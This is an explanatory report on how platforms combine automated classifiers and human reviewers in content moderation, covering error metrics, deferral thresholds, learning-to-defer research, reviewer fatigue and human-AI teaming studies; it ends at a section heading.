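# Human Review of Automated Moderation and Curation, and Firms That Restored It

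## Where people sit in automated moderation and curation

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules, for example by removing posts, attaching warning labels or banning accounts. Curation means choosing and ordering what users see, such as the posts in a feed or the stories on a front page. Software now does a large share of both, but people still write the rules, judge some of the items and hear some of the complaints. Firms have disagreed about how much of this work to leave to people. Several organisations cut people out of such systems and later brought some of them back, while Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is currently reducing human involvement.

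Software appeals to platforms largely because they make so many moderation decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, platforms file a record of each moderation decision that affects a user. The European Commission's public database held about 3.8 billion such records for a 180-day period in 2026, and platforms described 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That label may be unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million records from the eight largest social media platforms and found that some platforms' database records were inconsistent with their periodic reports. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of solely automated moderation but recorded decisions in the database as not fully automated.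 Part of the difficulty is that a moderation decision has several stages, and a person can be involved at any of them.

### From upload to appeal

Platforms often start by matching a new upload against earlier content. Yelp (2024), the business-review site, computes a "similarity hash" for each video, a fingerprint that is nearly the same for nearly identical files, and automatically discards any video whose hash matches one it has already removed. This works very well on copies but badly when a small change alters the meaning. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false health headline, a screenshot of that image, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. Matching loose enough to catch the screenshot also removes the true version.

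Content that doesn't match earlier material goes to a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to break a given rule. Language models can also do this. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, the policy text and the content, and returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues. Platforms therefore tend to screen with smaller models and save the large ones for posts involving sarcasm, cultural nuance or other ambiguity.

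To turn a probability into a decision, the operator picks a threshold between 0 and 1, and the system acts on items that score above it. Engineers tune the threshold on items whose correct labels they already know, aiming for a target error rate or cost. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts. An operator can also set two thresholds, so that software acts alone on the highest scores and sends items in the middle band to a person, which is called deferral.

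Deferred items wait in a review queue. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Previously, its reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or plainly harmless posts. A review may lead to removal, a warning cover, an age limit or a disabled account. It may also lead to demotion, which leaves the post online but shows it to fewer people, so that moderation overlaps with curation. The affected user can usually appeal. Engineers use the reviewers' decisions to train the next version of the classifier.

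### In the loop, on the loop, on appeal

A person is *in the loop* when the system's action cannot take effect until that person decides. YouTube says that in most of its moderation, software flags a video and a trained reviewer evaluates it before anything happens to it. In curation, an editor is in the loop if they must approve each story before it reaches a front page.

A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes staff who track the accuracy of models in use and adjust them when performance shifts. These staff mainly watch trends, so they can easily miss a single wrong removal.

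*Review on appeal* brings in a person only after the affected user objects. YouTube lets its software decide alone when the software's confidence is high, and a human reviews the video if the uploader appeals. According to a 2025 essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, European law also places qualified staff in platform moderation only after the initial decision.

*Full automation* means that no person judges the individual case, before or after the system acts. Yelp's discarded match is an example if nobody looks at it afterwards. An ordinary ranked feed is another, because nobody approves the order of the posts each user sees.

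Large platforms use several of these arrangements at once, and their practice may differ from their stated rules. An automated removal that nobody appeals is fully automated, even if the rules offered an appeal. A reviewer who approves everything in the queue adds little human oversight. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

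### Counting the mistakes

A moderation system can make two kinds of error. A false removal is action against content or an account that broke no rule, and a missed violation is rule-breaking content left in place. The ratio of false removals to missed violations depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all content (or of all views of content) that breaks the rules.

If 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, the prevalence of violations is 1%. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts would correctly flag 9,000 posts and miss 1,000. It would also flag 9,900 of the 990,000 posts that follow the rules, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Its *recall*, the share of violations it catches, would be 90%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, would be 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%.

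Now put reviewers in the loop. Suppose they clear 90% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 9,000 | 8,550 |
| False removals | 9,900 | 990 |
| Missed violations | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Precision | 48% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 85.5% |
| Human reviews to pay for | 0 | 18,900 |

The reviewers prevent 8,910 false removals and let 450 more violations through, or about 20 false removals prevented for each extra violation missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on the rule. It probably is for mild nudity, but for credible threats of violence, 450 extra misses might be far worse than several thousand wrongly hidden posts.

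The result depends mainly on how rare violations are. Without reviewers, the same classifier would have a precision of 91% at a prevalence of 10%, but 8% at a prevalence of 0.1%. A firm that advertises a "99% accurate" classifier therefore tells users very little about how many removals are wrong.

Figures from real platforms are better than those in the classifier-only column, but the errors are not negligible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was taken against content that broke no rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports on posts from the social network Bluesky that researchers labelled by hand. They judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, compared with 2.7% of posts drawn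 at random. Bluesky already uses both people and software to moderate, and they still missed some harmful posts.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate by having people recheck a sample of the removals. Recall is harder, because someone has to look for violations that nobody flagged. After the classifier in the example has run, about one in a thousand of the remaining posts breaks a rule, so a person who checks 10,000 of them will find about ten. Measuring prevalence takes a lot of checking for the same reason. Meta estimates it from samples of views, since a violating post that a million people saw does more damage than one that nobody opened. On Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views in the second quarter of 2026. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper method that samples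 risky and widely seen content more heavily, corrects statistically for the uneven sampling, and uses a language model to label the content after testing it on a reference set.

Platforms more often publish two other numbers, and both are poor measures of error. One is the count of removals. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Removing them raises the count by 10 million, though moderation has not improved and perhaps hardly anyone saw the spam. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a real case, in which Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. More nudity, better detection or over-removal could each have caused that rise.

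The other number is the reinstatement rate, the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals* reports that the very large platforms and search engines that disclosed outcomes in the EU for the second half of 2025 reversed their original decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of the complaints they decided (17.7 million of 45.3 million). People who appeal are not a random sample, and, as Davy points out, some groups are considerably more likely to appeal than others, so 39.1% can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

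In the worked example, 990 of the 9,540 removals after human review are wrong, an error rate of about 10%. If half of the wrongly treated users and 4% of the rightly treated ones appeal, and every appeal is decided correctly, the reinstatement rate is 59%. If a discouraging appeal form means that only a tenth of the wrongly treated users appeal, the rate drops to 22%, although the number of mistakes is the same. Neither reinstatement rate counts the 1,450 missed violations.

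Restoring a post does not always mean that removing it was a mistake. According to Meta's *Restored content*, the company restores posts when a once-malicious link has become harmless, and one successful appeal can restore many copies of the same post.

### The case for combining people and machines

The usual argument for hybrid systems, those that use both, is really four arguments, and they support different arrangements.

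People and machines make different mistakes. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with professional reviewers at identifying which of 1,500 videos advertisers would want to avoid. The reviewers reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the best models, matched them on recall (0.98) but had a precision of only 0.84. All six models mistook a Japanese video about caffeine addiction for drug content, while a reviewer approved a video about a fictional serial killer that every model classified correctly. The test favors the reviewers somewhat, because a senior colleague graded them by checking a sample of their own labels. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may well be smaller now. Combining people and machines helps only if each item reaches the right judge, and reviewers who see only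 flagged posts can't catch the violations that the classifier missed.

People handle context and new situations better than automated systems do. Reviewers can recognise a joke, a quotation or a piece of war reporting, and they can apply a rule to an event that happened after engineers trained the model. According to leaked Meta documents cited by the EFF, an American digital rights group, the company's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. Technical progress could weaken this argument more than the other three, because language models read context better than older classifiers do.

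Human decisions also provide training data for automated systems and an independent check on them. YouTube feeds its systems millions of data points from past reviews. Language models can now generate many training labels, and Kath and colleagues describe classifiers that did about as well when trained on machine-made labels as on expert ones. The independent check is harder to replace, since a system that scores its own decisions will tend to repeat its blind spots. This is a reason to have people audit samples, but it does not require a person in every decision.

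Finally, someone must answer for the decision. A banned user wants an explanation from somebody who could have decided otherwise, and the law sometimes requires one. A human reviewer is neither necessary nor sufficient for this accountability. The firm can answer for its software without a reviewer, and the EDPS paper warns against using one to deflect responsibility for what the software did.

### The case against

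Cost is the first consideration for most firms. Levi and colleagues put the cost of reviewing their 1,500 videos at $974 for people and between $25 and $459 for models, or about 65 cents a video for people and less than 2 cents for the cheapest model. At 65 cents each, the 18,900 reviews per million posts in the worked example would cost about $12,000, and these platforms receive many millions of posts.

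Human review also takes time. According to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, part of the Trust & Safety Professional Association's curriculum, queueing usually accounts for most of the delay between a report and a decision. A harmful post stays up while it waits for human review.

People are inconsistent, too. In research that Kath and colleagues summarise, annotators agreed only moderately on whether implicitly toxic statements were harmful, and their psychological traits affected what they counted as abuse. Two users who post the same joke can therefore get different decisions from different reviewers. An operator can set a model to give the same answer each time, though that answer may be wrong.

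The work also harms the people who do it. The EDPS paper describes subcontracted moderators who judge graphic violence and child abuse material within seconds, often without counselling. The EFF generally criticises automated moderation but says its main benefit is sparing people this work, while noting that the people who train the models are exposed to similar material.

The most damaging objection to human review is that it may change nothing despite its cost. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS paper describes heavy workloads, inadequate training and local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. Although an adviser handled every case, the software in effect made the decisions. Even without such pressure, people tend to accept a machine's suggestions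 when they should not, which is known as automation bias.

This last objection counts against badly equipped review, but better-equipped review may still be worth its cost. Meaningful human review needs a reviewer with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. A reviewer with a few seconds per item and a quota to meet lacks these. Providing them makes each review more expensive, so a firm that wants to do so has to be selective about which items it sends to a person.

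## Choosing which items a person reviews

A platform that sends human reviewers the posts its software scores between two thresholds can calculate both thresholds from a few costs and error rates. The right thresholds depend on the reviewers as well as the software.

### The basic rule

Suppose a post has probability *p* of breaking a rule. Let *a* be the loss from a false removal and *b* the loss from a missed violation, measured in the same unit. Removing the post has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*a*, because the probability that it breaks no rule is 1 − *p*. Leaving it up has an expected loss of *pb*. The software should choose the option with the smaller expected loss, so a decision without a person has an expected loss of min(*pb*, (1 − *p*)*a*).

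Asking a person costs *c* for the review itself. Reviewers also make mistakes. They wrongly remove a share *e*₀ of the innocent posts they see and wrongly clear a share *e*₁ of the violations. It is therefore worth sending the post to a person when

min(*pb*, (1 − *p*)*a*) > *c* + *e*₀(1 − *p*)*a* + *e*₁*pb*

If *a* = *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and both error rates are 10%, the right-hand side is 2 for every value of *p*, with 1 for the review and 1 for the reviewer's expected mistakes. A person should see the post if 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*) are both above 2, which means *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If reviewers err 30% of the time, the right-hand side rises to 4 and the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6. At 40%, no value of *p* qualifies, and the platform would do better to leave every decision to the software.

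| False removal (*a*) | Missed violation (*b*) | Review (*c*) | Reviewer error rates | Send to a person when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | never |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.42 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.58 and 0.98 |

The band also moves when one mistake is worse than the other. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false removal, as it might be for credible threats, people should review only posts that are probably innocent, and the software should remove anything above 0.42 by itself. For a permanent account ban, where a wrongful ban is the worse mistake, the band runs from 0.58 to 0.98. Using the same pair of thresholds for every rule is therefore a poor design. Deciding how bad each mistake is also determines most of the policy. Setting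 *b* at 100, for example, means the software removes some posts that are more likely to be innocent than not, which many people would object to.

All of this assumes that *p* is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of posts with a score of 0.9 break the rule. If only 70% do, the software removes posts on its own that it should have sent to a person. In the second row of the table, each of those removals has an expected cost of 3 instead of 2.

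Changes in prevalence can do much more damage. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on a training set in which half the posts are violations, and a platform then uses it on posts of which only 1% are. A score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 in training, but on the platform the odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Software that acts without human review on scores above 0.8 would be wrong about eleven times in twelve on posts that score 0.9. Operators can correct this by having people label a random sample of posts at each score level, but they have to repeat the labeling as the content changes.

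With language models, it isn't obvious which output to use as the score. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tried the length of a model's reasoning, because they expected models to write more when a question is hard for them. They tested this on 500 of the hardest questions from a mathematics benchmark. Sending the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning to a person cut the error rate of Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, from 3% to about 1% on the questions it still answered. Using reasoning length gave no improvement for OpenAI's o3. An operator who changes models may therefore need a new signal as well as a new threshold.

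### Learning to defer

The idea of a classifier that abstains when its uncertainty is high goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel pointed out in 2018 that this approach ignores how well the reviewer will judge the items they receive. Two posts may both score 0.6, but if one is in a language the reviewer reads well and the other is in a dialect they barely know, sending them the second gains little. The 2018 framework, *learning to defer*, accounts for the particular expert's strengths and biases.

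*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard form of the resulting rule, which is to defer to the reviewer when the reviewer's probability of being right about an item is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. This is the cost rule above with *a* = *b* and *c* = 0, except that the reviewer's error rate varies from item to item and the system has to learn it.

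Training such a system is awkward because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, while the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag solved this in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more possible output alongside the labels. For each training example, their method raises the output for the correct label. It also raises the "defer" output, but only if the expert got that example right. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" is the highest output. They proved that minimising their smooth substitute for the number of mistakes also minimises the number itself.

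The method needs the expert's answers on many training examples. Platforms have plenty of past decisions, but mostly about posts that had already been flagged. The method also involves training the classifier to complement the expert, which Zellinger and Thomson consider impractical for very large models that a firm rents. Recent systems for language models often leave the model unchanged and add a small, separately trained model to decide when to defer.

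### When the queue is limited

Neither the cost rule nor basic learning to defer accounts for the number of reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. With fixed thresholds, too many posts enter the queue on a busy day, and all of them wait. On a quiet day, reviewers run out of borderline posts even though they have time to catch errors further from the threshold.

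Lykouris and Weng's algorithm compares two losses for each new post. The first is the expected harm if the software decides alone, summed over the time people will keep viewing the post. The second is the delay the post would cause for others, which the algorithm estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post joins the queue for human review only if the first loss, suitably weighted, is larger. Lykouris and Weng prove that the algorithm's excess loss over a benchmark with the same review capacity grows only with the square root of how long posts stay in circulation, while with software alone or people alone it can grow in proportion to that time.

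A backlog raises *c* in the basic rule. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for question answering, and a simple case of its model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose reviewers finish at most one item per period, with probability *μ*, and each waiting item adds a penalty of *h* per period. If nothing else arrives, adding an item to a queue of *n* increases the total waiting penalty by *h*(*n* + 1)/*μ* on average. With *h* = 0.1 and *μ* = 0.5, a backlog of nine items adds 2 to *c*. In the first worked example, *c* would rise from 1 to 3 and the band would narrow from 0.2–0.8 to 0.4–0.6, as it did when the reviewers' error rates tripled.

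Saketos and colleagues tested a queue-aware method against one that ignored the queue, using medical exam questions and a small Qwen model. Ignoring the queue did no harm when the experts cleared every deferred question before the next one arrived, but it hurt performance when they worked more slowly. Saketos and colleagues, like Lykouris and Weng, assume that the expert is always right.

A narrow band has another drawback. The platform gets no label for a post that nobody reviews, so if the software is wrongly confident about some type of post, it stops sending that type to the people who would have exposed the mistake. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve future decisions. Saketos and colleagues start from deliberately pessimistic estimates of the model's accuracy, so that the model defers more posts to people until enough reviews have come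 in.

The best evidence on moderation capacity comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), for which native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. About 0.29% were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later. No threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, reached high recall only with very low precision.

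The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. In a million tweets, that top group would contain 32,000 tweets, of which roughly 1,450, or about one in 22, would be hateful. A reviewer could not read all million tweets but could read these 32,000, though it would be tedious.

With a fixed number of reviewers, the order of the queue matters more than the thresholds. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who began with tweets that had both a high hate score and high engagement in the first ten minutes. At reported staffing levels, this prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. About 1,000 moderators would have been enough to greatly reduce this engagement in German, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would have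 cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

The researchers conclude that hate persisted because of how the platform allocated resources, not technical limits. Their simulation supports this fairly well for English and German, particularly since they assumed slower and more expensive reviewing than platforms probably use. The case is weaker for Arabic because detection was especially poor in the non-European languages. Even the trained annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, so more staff would not settle every case.

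### Routing experiments on moderation data

Two experiments from 2026 tested more elaborate routing on moderation data. Both used labels already in the dataset, which the researchers treated as correct, instead of having working moderators review the items.

In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work for the moderation vendor Zefr, asked language models to label content and trained a small second model to predict whether each label was right. The second model used the probabilities the language model gave to the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and two special answers, one for missing evidence and one for a policy that did not settle the case. A platform could also use the special answers to route work, sending cases with unclear evidence to a senior reviewer and cases with unclear policy to the people who write it. Having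 the language models reason step by step before answering raised their confidence and made calibration worse, so the researchers left it out of the main results.

In a test on a set of English texts published by OpenAI, GPT-4o mini got 150 of 900 decisions wrong. The best simple method, which defers when the two likeliest answers have similar probabilities, sent 331 items to people, while the second model sent 148. The published accuracy scores imply that the simple method caught about 117 of the errors and the second model about 105. The second model therefore caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews.

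The savings are less clear. Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost fell from $132 with the simple method to $38, compared with $127 for trusting the language model every time. However, their formula adds the cost of an error for each one missed and subtracts it for each one caught, so it counts the benefit of review twice. Their figures imply that an error costs about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80.

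Adding the cost of the 45 missed errors brings the total to about $118. This is far below the $207 that the simple method would cost on the same basis, but only $9 below the cost of never asking anyone. If reviewers got a tenth of their items wrong, the $9 saving would disappear.

The price of an error in the study is the estimated revenue a business loses when customers leave, which omits most of the harm to a user whose post or account the platform wrongly removes. Review would look much better with a higher price for errors, so this result does not show that human review is a waste of money.

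The gains were also less consistent on a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. The comparison used a standard measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is chance. The second model scored higher than the best simple method for GPT-4o mini (88.7% against 84.0%) but lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (68.3% against 75.2%). It saved nothing on the Qwen and Llama models. These are all older models, and the pattern may differ for current ones.

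In *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the operator sets a maximum error rate for people and software together, rather than setting prices. The system tries to stay below that rate with as few reviews as possible. It uses each human answer to estimate where the classifier tends to go wrong and corrects later scores accordingly. It also regularly recalculates how much confidence to require before the software acts alone.

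In the hate-speech test, Zhang and colleagues ran eight existing detectors, with an error target of 5%, on 7,838 texts that language models had written and people had labelled as hateful or not. They compared their method with plain deferral, which calibrates a detector's confidence but never corrects its scores, and with a version that makes a single correction at the start. The figures for five of the detectors show how much the workload depends on the routing method.

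| Detector | Detector's own error rate | Sent to people: plain deferral | Sent to people: one correction, then deferral | Sent to people: continual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 15.3% | 35.7% | 30.2% | 15.6% |
| TweetHate | 14.5% | 41.9% | 35.3% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 54.0% | 31.8% | 21.5% |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 34.5% | 70.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 44.7% | 68.8% | 40.7% | 30.2% |

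Across all eight detectors, the new method sent between 15.6% and 30.2% of the texts to people. Stricter targets sent more. For Perspective, a widely used commercial detector, the share was 42.2% at a 1% target and 13.7% at a 10% target. The share also fell over time, from 41.4% of the first 500 texts to 16.8% of the last 500 at the 5% target.

The average error rates ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so the system did not always meet the target. These rates were also calculated as if reviewers made no mistakes. With Perspective, the combined error was 3.71%, all of it from texts that the software decided alone. If people were wrong about a tenth of the 21.5% of texts sent to them, the total would rise by more than 2 percentage points, to nearly 6%, even before their wrong answers made the corrections less accurate.

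A target for overall error also works poorly for most feeds. Only 0.29% of the tweets in the hate-speech audit were hateful, so a platform that removed nothing would have had an error rate of 0.29%, well below a 5% target. To use *Careful Judge* on ordinary posts, an operator would need separate targets for false removals and missed violations.

### When reviewers' accuracy changes

So far the reviewers' error rates have been fixed numbers that the operator could measure once and put into the rule. If those rates depend on which items people receive, changing the thresholds will also change the error rates, and the operator can't work out the best band from old measurements.

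*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard deferral methods tend to send items to people more often when similar items were rare in training, because the software's predictions are less certain. In one chest X-ray dataset, only 3.2% of the training images showed the condition to be detected. Three methods deferred about 10% of all cases, but between 38% and 48% of those with the condition. When the researchers removed training examples of the largest class from a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, that class's share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90%.

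They then tested the effect on 226 people recruited online. Each participant sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, with no feedback. Some saw an even mix, and others saw a mix that was 90% one kind. People did worse on whichever kind was common. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time in the even mix, 62% when most of the images were smooth, and 79% when few were. In the mostly smooth group, accuracy on the rare non-smooth images was 86%.

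Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. When participants in the lopsided groups switched answers, they were more often wrong after a longer run. This exploratory result conflicts with earlier research on visual search, including airport screening, in which people tend to miss rare targets.

Moderation queues can consist mostly of innocent posts. In the hate-speech audit, about 95% of the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets would be innocent. If the galaxy result carries over, reviewers of such a queue would make more false removals, and if the airport result does, they would miss more violations. Professional moderators probably learn what their queue looks like, which might reduce the false removals. Telling new reviewers about the mix, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, would be easy, and a platform could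 check whether it helps by adding posts with known answers to the queue.

Accuracy also changes with time at work. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If both of a moderator's error rates rose by the same amount, from about 17% to 28%, the band in the worked example would shrink from 0.27–0.73 to 0.38–0.62.

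Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that accounts for fatigue. It tracks how many items a person has already handled and uses that count to choose the next deferral, within a fixed budget of reviews. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The tasks were image classification, and none used moderation data.

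On a set of everyday images, the researchers averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between person and machine. With simulated reviewers who did not tire, the new method scored 79.6 out of 100, against 78.8 for the best older one. When reviewers tired quickly, the scores were 72.4 and 67.4. The systems were trained for the fatigue pattern they were tested on, but the new method had a similar advantage when the pattern was new to them. It also did best with a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The individual answers in that test were still simulated.

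Mou and colleagues study moderation more directly, using 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. Their system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and uses the expert's recent record. It raised combined accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1% with simulated experts who got steadily worse, and from 93.0% to 93.9% with those who improved with practice. Each session was only ten tweets long, so accuracy changed over far fewer items than it would in a working day.

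For ordinary images, they could also replay the actual answers of three human annotators. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could easily be chance. This is better evidence than a simulated curve, but it comes from only three people with 200 answers each. The annotators also answered a fixed list of images, so the routing could not affect how tired they became.

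In the simulated version of the image test, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. A platform might get much of the gain by scheduling hard cases early in a shift, without tracking anyone's accuracy from minute to minute. That would avoid one risk Mou and colleagues raise, that an employer could use the records to monitor individual workers.

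The other risk is to oversight, because a system that classifies its reviewers as tired leaves more decisions to the software, including some that the software gets wrong. It then collects fewer of the reviewers' answers, so it may not detect that they have recovered unless it keeps sending them some cases.

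## Whether a reviewer with machine advice does better than either alone

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *delegation*, or deferral, which splits the cases between software and people, from *assistance*, in which a person decides each case after seeing the software's recommendation. Moderation often mixes the two, because a reviewer who receives a flagged post already knows that the software suspected it. Good results for delegation don't show that the software's advice helps reviewers.

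### The average result

The broadest evidence on assistance comes from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, many of which tested several conditions, giving 370 effect sizes in total.

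The researchers measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The pair outperformed both people and the AI alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The meta-analysis includes one team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the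 AI's advice.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a moderator does when deciding whether to remove a post. They seemed to do better when they created something (*g* = 0.19), though that difference could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

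These experiments mostly used older classifiers, and their results varied widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. But a much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that the loss persists with newer systems. It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

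The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and excluding outliers shrinks it to −0.20. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. But the two sets of studies barely overlap, so this is a real replication, though by the same team.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pessimistic conclusion comes from how researchers design these experiments. They reanalysed the original 74 papers and found that the typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 papers gave any participants this feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both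 explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty range includes zero.

None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. The argument is plausible for moderators, who do the job for months, but only if they find out which of their decisions were wrong. A reviewer who never hears about successful appeals is little better off than the participants who got no feedback.

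Reviews of a single field can sound more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, and most reported benefits from human-AI teams. This result is compatible with the meta-analyses, since a doctor with software can do better than a doctor alone and still do worse than the software alone.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A reviewer with machine advice can lose accuracy by trusting the advice too much (automation bias) or by disregarding it when it is right (under-reliance). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2023 radiology research in which people discounted the AI's advice when it was correct.

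Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both mistakes in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Participants recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgment. The researchers divided the participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

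One group saw the evidence, the reasoning and the AI's judgment. When the judgment was right, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, who were right 61.5% of the time. This automation bias occurred even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken. The gains and losses largely offset each other, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

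Another group saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was not. The debate neither misled people when the AI's own judgment was wrong nor helped them when it was right. The same was true of search results alone, which a separate group saw. Jain and colleagues think both groups may have ignored what they were shown.

Only one of the nine forms of help significantly raised overall accuracy. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or judgment. People who saw these were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's judgment was correct and 64.0% when it was wrong, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A moderation tool could copy this design by showing a reviewer the relevant rule, a translation, or the original of an edited image, while hiding the software's score.

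### What the division of cases and the evidence each added

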